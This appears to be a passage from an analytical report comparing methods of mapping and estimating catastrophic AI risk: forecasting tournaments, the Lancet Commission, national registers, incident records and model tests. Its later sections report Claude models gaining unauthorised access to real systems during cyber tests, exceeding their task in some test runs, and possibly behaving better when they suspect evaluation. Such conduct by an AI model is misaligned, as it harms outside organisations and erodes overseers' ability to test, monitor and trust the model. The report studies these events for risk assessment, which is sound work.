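| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts | 2% | 6% | 6% |

Hadshar compares the first two columns and concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates. But the follow-up question was about human extinction in general and didn't mention AI. Each group's answers match its earlier estimates for extinction from any cause, so the change in question could explain the whole increase. The respondents probably had AI in mind, and the first two columns cover only the people who answered the survey. Still, this is weak evidence of how a superforecaster would revise the 0.38% today.

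The organisers also asked how participants would spend money and researchers' time. With an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers to divide among the hazards, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these hazards, superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear risk. They probably thought AI was short of funding compared with nuclear weapons, as Hadshar also suggests. People can therefore agree with the Statement on AI Risk about priorities and still think a nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

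### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a much broader comparison, which includes smoking and high blood pressure as well as nuclear war and malicious AI. The Commission compared them using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

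It defined a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100, and used the difference in DALYs as the measure of what policy could save. They then sorted the threats into a pyramid with three levels:

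- threats that could cause human extinction by 2100;
- "major catastrophic threats", each worth more than a billion DALYs;
- the wider range of causes that shape people's health.

The top two levels contain the 17 threats. A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of COVID-19. It is equivalent to roughly 20 million deaths if each person loses 50 years of life. Because the losses can build up over 75 years, income inequality and low educational attainment qualify as catastrophic, although neither would meet any of the thresholds for AI catastrophes in the studies described earlier. Obesity has the largest figure, at 23.1 billion DALYs.

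Only two threats reached the top level: malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). The Commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could also cause extinction but excluded them as too unlikely this century. The tournament's figures support this choice, since superforecasters put the probability of extinction from all natural hazards of this kind at 0.0043%.

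The Commission also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made any, and the researchers thought it was too early to quantify the danger. This is a weaker reason, because forecasters had already estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built an AI that could.

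### Where the Commission's odds came from

In the Commission's report, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Anderson traces both figures to the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters' unrounded estimate was 0.38%. The figures in *The Lancet* therefore do not independently confirm the tournament's results. Readers could also assume the forecasts are as recent as the report, but they were four years old when it was published.

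The figures don't quite fit the Commission's category either. The tournament's question covered extinction caused by AI in any way, including by a system nobody told to do harm. Malicious use is only one of those ways, so its probability should be lower, but the figures don't show by how much.

DALYs are also a poor measure of extinction. If extinction took 50 years of life from each of eight billion people, the loss would be 400 billion DALYs. Multiplying by the probability gives an expected loss of 1.5 billion DALYs with the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 12 billion with the specialists' 3%. Both exceed the Commission's threshold of one billion but are well below the figure for obesity. Most people who worry about extinction would reject that ranking, partly because the calculation ignores everyone who would never be born.

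The Commission's results for education show the same problem. Better education reduces the projected burden partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth, since fewer people means less illness. By this measure, a world without people has no disease. The pyramid's separate top level avoids this absurdity, but governments then can't use the ranking from obesity downwards to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction compared with preventing obesity.

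### RAND, the UK register and the Global Challenges Foundation

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. AEI's *Global Existential Risks* reproduces the law's definitions, which do not specify a number of deaths. The law named six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment with funding from the Department of Homeland Security, to inform the Federal Emergency Management Agency's response to the law.

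RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* summarises what researchers know about each hazard and estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible". Its AI chapter covers possible outcomes including nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the loss of human control over the future. Nuclear war and pandemics also have their own chapters.

National risk registers cover less extreme events and rank them in more detail. The UK's 2025 National Risk Register places each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, much like the "believable" worst case that Haugen and Rausand describe, and then score it. They estimate the chance that the scenario happens within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for malicious attacks. An attack and a flood with the same likelihood score can therefore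 have quite different annual probabilities.

The grid is useful for deciding which emergencies to rehearse, but it doesn't separate the worst ones by severity. Its top impact level starts at about 1,000 deaths in the UK and also includes the worst-case pandemic, with hundreds of thousands of deaths. Human extinction would have to go there as well. AI has no entry of its own on the grid because the government treats it as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage gradually, and assesses such risks separately.

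The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) describes five risks in essays by specialists: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It includes asteroids, which the Lancet Commission dropped, but has no chapter on natural pandemics.

Denise Garcia, who wrote its essay on AI, thinks the gravest danger comes from connecting AI to the command and control of nuclear weapons, which could cause false alarms or leave leaders too little time to think. Wilfred Wan, who wrote about weapons of mass destruction, accepts that this is important but worries more about conventional and nuclear forces becoming entangled. Their subjects overlap, since a nuclear exchange that followed an AI system's misreading of a satellite image could be classified under AI or under weapons of mass destruction.

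### One pandemic under two headings

These studies use "AI" to mean different things, so an engineered pandemic that someone caused with the help of an AI model would fall into different categories depending on the study.

| Study | What it counts as AI risk | Where the AI-assisted pandemic belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Any catastrophe that AI causes | AI and engineered pathogens |
| Lancet Commission | Malicious use | AI |
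| RAND | The use and development of AI | AI and pandemics |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Military decision-making | Weapons of mass destruction |

The Lancet Commission handles this case most neatly, because its pandemic category covers only natural outbreaks. But an engineered pandemic that didn't involve AI doesn't clearly belong to any of its 17 threats.

An AI-assisted pandemic can change the order of a list of risks. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 4% for nuclear war, 3% for AI without a pandemic, 2.5% for a pandemic without AI, and 2% for an AI-assisted pandemic. No two of these happen together, so the true total is 11.5%.

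| Where the analyst puts the AI-assisted pandemic | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 11.5% |
| Under pandemics | 3% | 4.5% | 4% | 11.5% |
| Under both | 5% | 4.5% | 4% | 13.5% |
| Under neither | 3% | 2.5% | 4% | 9.5% |

Moving the 2% from AI to pandemics reverses the ranking. Nuclear war can come first, second or last, although its probability is 4% throughout. The result in the last row can easily occur when one team writes about AI and another about disease, and each assumes the other has covered the overlap.

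The tournament's ranking depends less on how the analyst counts overlapping risks than this example does, at least at the top. Suppose the superforecasters' medians came from a single person, who put the risk of catastrophe at 2.13% from AI and 1.8% from both kinds of pathogens. If AI-assisted pandemics made up more than about a third of a percentage point, counting them only as pandemics would put pathogens ahead of AI. That is quite possible, since it is less than half of the 0.8% for engineered pathogens. Nuclear weapons would lose first place only if AI caused almost half of all nuclear catastrophes and the analyst counted those under AI alone. For extinction, AI stays first in every case. Even if AI caused all of the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and the analyst counted none of that under AI, about 0.3% would remain for AI.

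The overlap between AI and pandemic risks will probably grow as AI becomes part of biological research, a trend that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes. If most laboratories use AI, nearly every engineered pathogen will be AI-assisted in some sense, and analysts will have to decide how much help is enough to count. One reasonable test is whether the attack would have failed without AI, although that is hard to judge even after an attack.

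Governments can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing countermeasures instead of hazards. Suppose that, in the example, 1 percentage point of the 2.5% for pandemics without AI comes from engineered pathogens and the rest from natural ones. If checks on orders of synthetic DNA halved the chance of any engineered pandemic, they would remove 1 point of AI-assisted risk and half a point of the risk without AI, a total of 1.5 points whether the analyst counts AI-assisted pandemics under AI or under pandemics.

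## How reliable the maps and estimates are

A map of AI risks can be unreliable in several ways. Two people may classify the same risk differently, the list may omit a risk that later occurs, forecasts may be wrong, or a model's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Reliability in one of these respects is little evidence of reliability in the others. For example, people may agree on how to classify every risk in a list that omits the worst one.

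### Whether coders agree

One reviewer coded each entry in the MIT repository, so one way to check the labels is to have a second person code the entries. Rao and colleagues ran a similar check with a language model, which matched the human label 83% of the time. Two coders who picked among the seven domains at random, in roughly the proportions the repository uses, would agree on about 17% of entries by chance. The 83% figure is therefore about four-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is respectable for categories that overlap.

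Rao and colleagues also compared the model's labels with human labels for 50 risks from their own data, and found 84% agreement. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 71% to 92%. When they checked the labels throughout their finished catalogue by hand, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. The results probably differ because someone who sees a label only has to decide whether it is defensible, while someone who starts from scratch has to pick one of several defensible labels. Labelling from scratch is the better guide to whether separate teams would produce the same map, but this comparison was between a model and people, and two people might agree more or less often.

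Coders can also agree well overall but poorly on the categories that matter most for catastrophic risk. Fewer than 1% of the risks that developers named involve AI pursuing its own goals. A coder could misclassify all of them and lower overall agreement by less than one percentage point. Anyone who studies loss of control therefore needs separate agreement figures for that subdomain.

The choice of categories can affect the results more than the choice of coder. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of developers' risks under the MIT scheme. The equivalent category made up more than 62% under DeepMind's older scheme, which has no category for safety failures, because risks that didn't fit elsewhere were put there.

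### Whether lists anticipated later incidents

Rao and colleagues' comparison of lists with recorded harms tests overlap, since the lists and the incidents come from much the same years. A test of foresight would compare a list with incidents that happened after it was written. The events of 2026 allow a rough version of this test.

AI pursuing its own goals accounted for under 1% of the 869 incidents recorded by January 2025, so a ranking of hazards by incident count would have put it near the bottom. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic found cases involving its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The MIT taxonomy had included a suitable subdomain since 2024, so researchers' lists were a better guide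 to this hazard than the incident record.

The taxonomies deserve only part of the credit for anticipating these incidents, because a category can be so broad that almost any event fits it. The MIT subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness", for example, would fit nearly every malfunction. A better test of a list is what precaution it would have led someone to take. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. An entry that read "an agent under test reaches real systems" might have prompted someone to check the connection. The MIT subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals" probably wouldn't have, and whether it even fits is debatable, since someone classifying the incidents could reasonably blame the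 people who set up the test.

The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a batch of transcripts it had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a Claude reviewer may overlook the same problems that the Claude model in the transcript overlooked.

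### How accurate the forecasters have been

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
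| Score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse. But both overestimated some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did in 2024.

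Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

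Newer forecasts of AI show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026.

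Todd chose which forecasts to review, so his piece is less systematic than the tournament's scoring. Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. This is a problem for risk analysts because SaferAI uses Cybench, among other benchmarks, to estimate the damage from cyberattacks.

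AI systems now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, by a margin that could easily have been luck. But AI forecasters, like human ones, are poor at forecasting AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. AI forecasters were also noticeably worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Risk analysts depend on such questions to estimate how adding a safeguard would change the chance of harm.

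### Faster progress and greater risk

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the risk. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgements:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(advanced AI arrives by 2100) × P(catastrophe | it arrives)

Recent benchmark scores bear mainly on the chance that advanced AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gave advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it did. Her overall estimate would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median in the tournament. If she became certain that advanced AI was coming, her estimate would rise to 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' 3%. But the same 0.4% could come from a 10% chance of arrival and a 4% chance of extinction, in which case certainty about arrival would raise her estimate to 4%.

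The second judgement might also rise or fall. Faster progress is a good reason to raise it, because it leaves less time to develop safeguards. But if models become far more capable than expected and do less damage than expected at that level, a given amount of capability is less dangerous than people thought. The results of the laboratory trial with novices supported this, at least for the models of 2025. Todd also notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. On balance, the surprises of the past few years probably justify somewhat higher estimates of risk from people whose doubts were mostly about timing, but give much less reason to change to those who expected powerful AI all along and thought people would manage it.

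### Why rare-event probabilities resist testing

One might hope simply to wait and see whose probabilities are right. Suppose one analyst thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and another thinks it is 1%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance of occurring if the first is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so each quiet year favours the first analyst by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To favour her by 20 to 1 takes *T* quiet years, where

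(0.999/0.99)^*T* = 20, so *T* = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

| Years without a catastrophe | Odds in favour of 0.1% over 1%, starting from even |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 77 | 2 to 1 |
| 331 | 20 to 1 |

The calculation also assumes that the annual risk stays constant for more than three centuries, although the technology changes every few months. A catastrophe would provide evidence faster, by shifting the odds tenfold towards 1% in a single year.

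Counting near misses could show sooner which analyst is right. If one serious near miss in 50 becomes a catastrophe, the first analyst should expect such near misses in 5% of years and the second in 50%. About five years without one would then favour the first analyst by 20 to 1. This calculation depends on the one-in-50 figure, which is as hard to measure for AI as it was for the Cuban missile crisis.

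Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that trusting whoever has the best record on other questions fails for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that one would need to score around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better. They conclude that overestimating rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

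That claim is too strong, because the totals assume that the two people forecast different sets of events, so luck in which events happen outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the first rule. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Such a test could use rare floods or bank failures. The results would help with AI only if skill at judging those events carries over to judging an AI takeover, and there is no obvious reason it should.

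### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a probability estimate provides one only if it has some basis. They see three possible bases.

An inductive estimate rests on past cases. Car insurers can use the records of similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Trends in AI incidents don't help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons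 that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the technology people fear.

A deductive estimate rests on a theory. For example, astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics also gives an idea of how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain, but this involves shakier assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.

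Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates for extinction was 12%, at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates. In their written reasons, participants speculated about what an AI might want and used hardly any quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

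Policymakers may misread estimates of the chance of doom. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put it at only 15%.

Much of this is convincing. It fits the tournament's finding that months of debate changed few minds, and Saeri and colleagues describe their Delphi figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The policy implications are less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay reasonably asks how they can know this if the probabilities are so unreliable. A government that declines to act has also judged that the risk is too small to justify acting, and not stating a probability doesn't make that judgement better founded.

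Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for ordinary laws, but it is harder to apply when the people who might be harmed never agreed to it, as would be true of almost everyone in a catastrophe.

A better reply to their argument is that many decisions don't need a precise number. Suppose a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The programme saves $1 trillion multiplied by the probability of the disaster, so it breaks even when that equals its price. Two advisers, who put the probability at 0.4% and 3%, would give this advice:

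| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability | Adviser who believes 0.4% | Adviser who believes 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Fund it | Fund it |
| $10 billion | 1% | Don't fund it | Fund it |
| $100 billion | 10% | Don't fund it | Don't fund it |

Their disagreement matters only for the middle programme. A government could fund the cheapest one based on a range, as long as it had reason to think the whole range lay above 0.1%. If two programmes cost the same, an official only needs to know which removes more risk.

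Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The remaining dispute is about expensive measures such as halting development, which make sense only if the risk is high. Their criticism holds for those measures, because nobody has an estimate solid enough to show either that the probability is above 10% or that it is below 0.1%.

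### What tests of models can show

Model tests seem more reliable because they involve observation. When a model does something harmful in a test, that is strong evidence that the hazard exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one such case, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

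The rate itself is less informative. With 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. It also applies only to tests like this one, where AISI deliberately left internet access on and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. The risk has fallen if training was the cause, but if the models behaved better because they were aware of the evaluation, the risk may be unchanged and the test no longer measures it.

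AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't show that the model behaved better because of this suspicion, but the possibility weakens the evidence from such tests. If a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test cases and treats them like real use, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If only the 4% of cases in which it didn't suspect a test count as evidence, the evaluator has 40 cases, and the limit rises to about 7%.

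Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which the company deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and direct assessments of the current ones. Some of it, including the experiments, supports only the weaker claim that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on all the evidence together. Combining the evidence would help less if the different kinds shared a weakness. The report lists one possibility, that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

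Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and models have been improving faster than most forecasters expected.

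The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, based on some examples that the public version leaves out.

Evaluators can remain uncertain even with more access to a company's data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the data that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible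 that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty: researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. As long as that is so, a bad score is much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a good score is that it is safe.

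### What each method can support

The methods can support different kinds of claims. Showing that a hazard exists takes much less evidence than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and a method that is good at one may be useless for the other.

| Method | That a hazard exists | That a route to harm is coherent | An ordering | A probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies and catalogues | Suggest candidates | No | No, since mentions measure attention | No |
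| Incident records | Yes | Yes, for harms that have happened | Only among common, visible harms | Only for frequent harms in a stable setting |
| Engineering hazard analysis | Yes, within the system analysed | Yes | Often, among safeguards | Only with measured failure rates |
| Scenarios and exercises | Suggest candidates and missing safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Expert elicitation | Suggests candidates | Partly, through the experts' reasons | Weakly, if the gaps are large and survive regrouping | Records what the experts believe |
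| Numerical risk models | No, they start from a known hazard | Yes, if the steps are explicit | Often, among safeguards | Only as sound as the weakest important input |
| Tests of models | Yes, if the model shows the ability or behaviour | For single steps | Between models under the same conditions | For behaviour in the test, not for a catastrophe |
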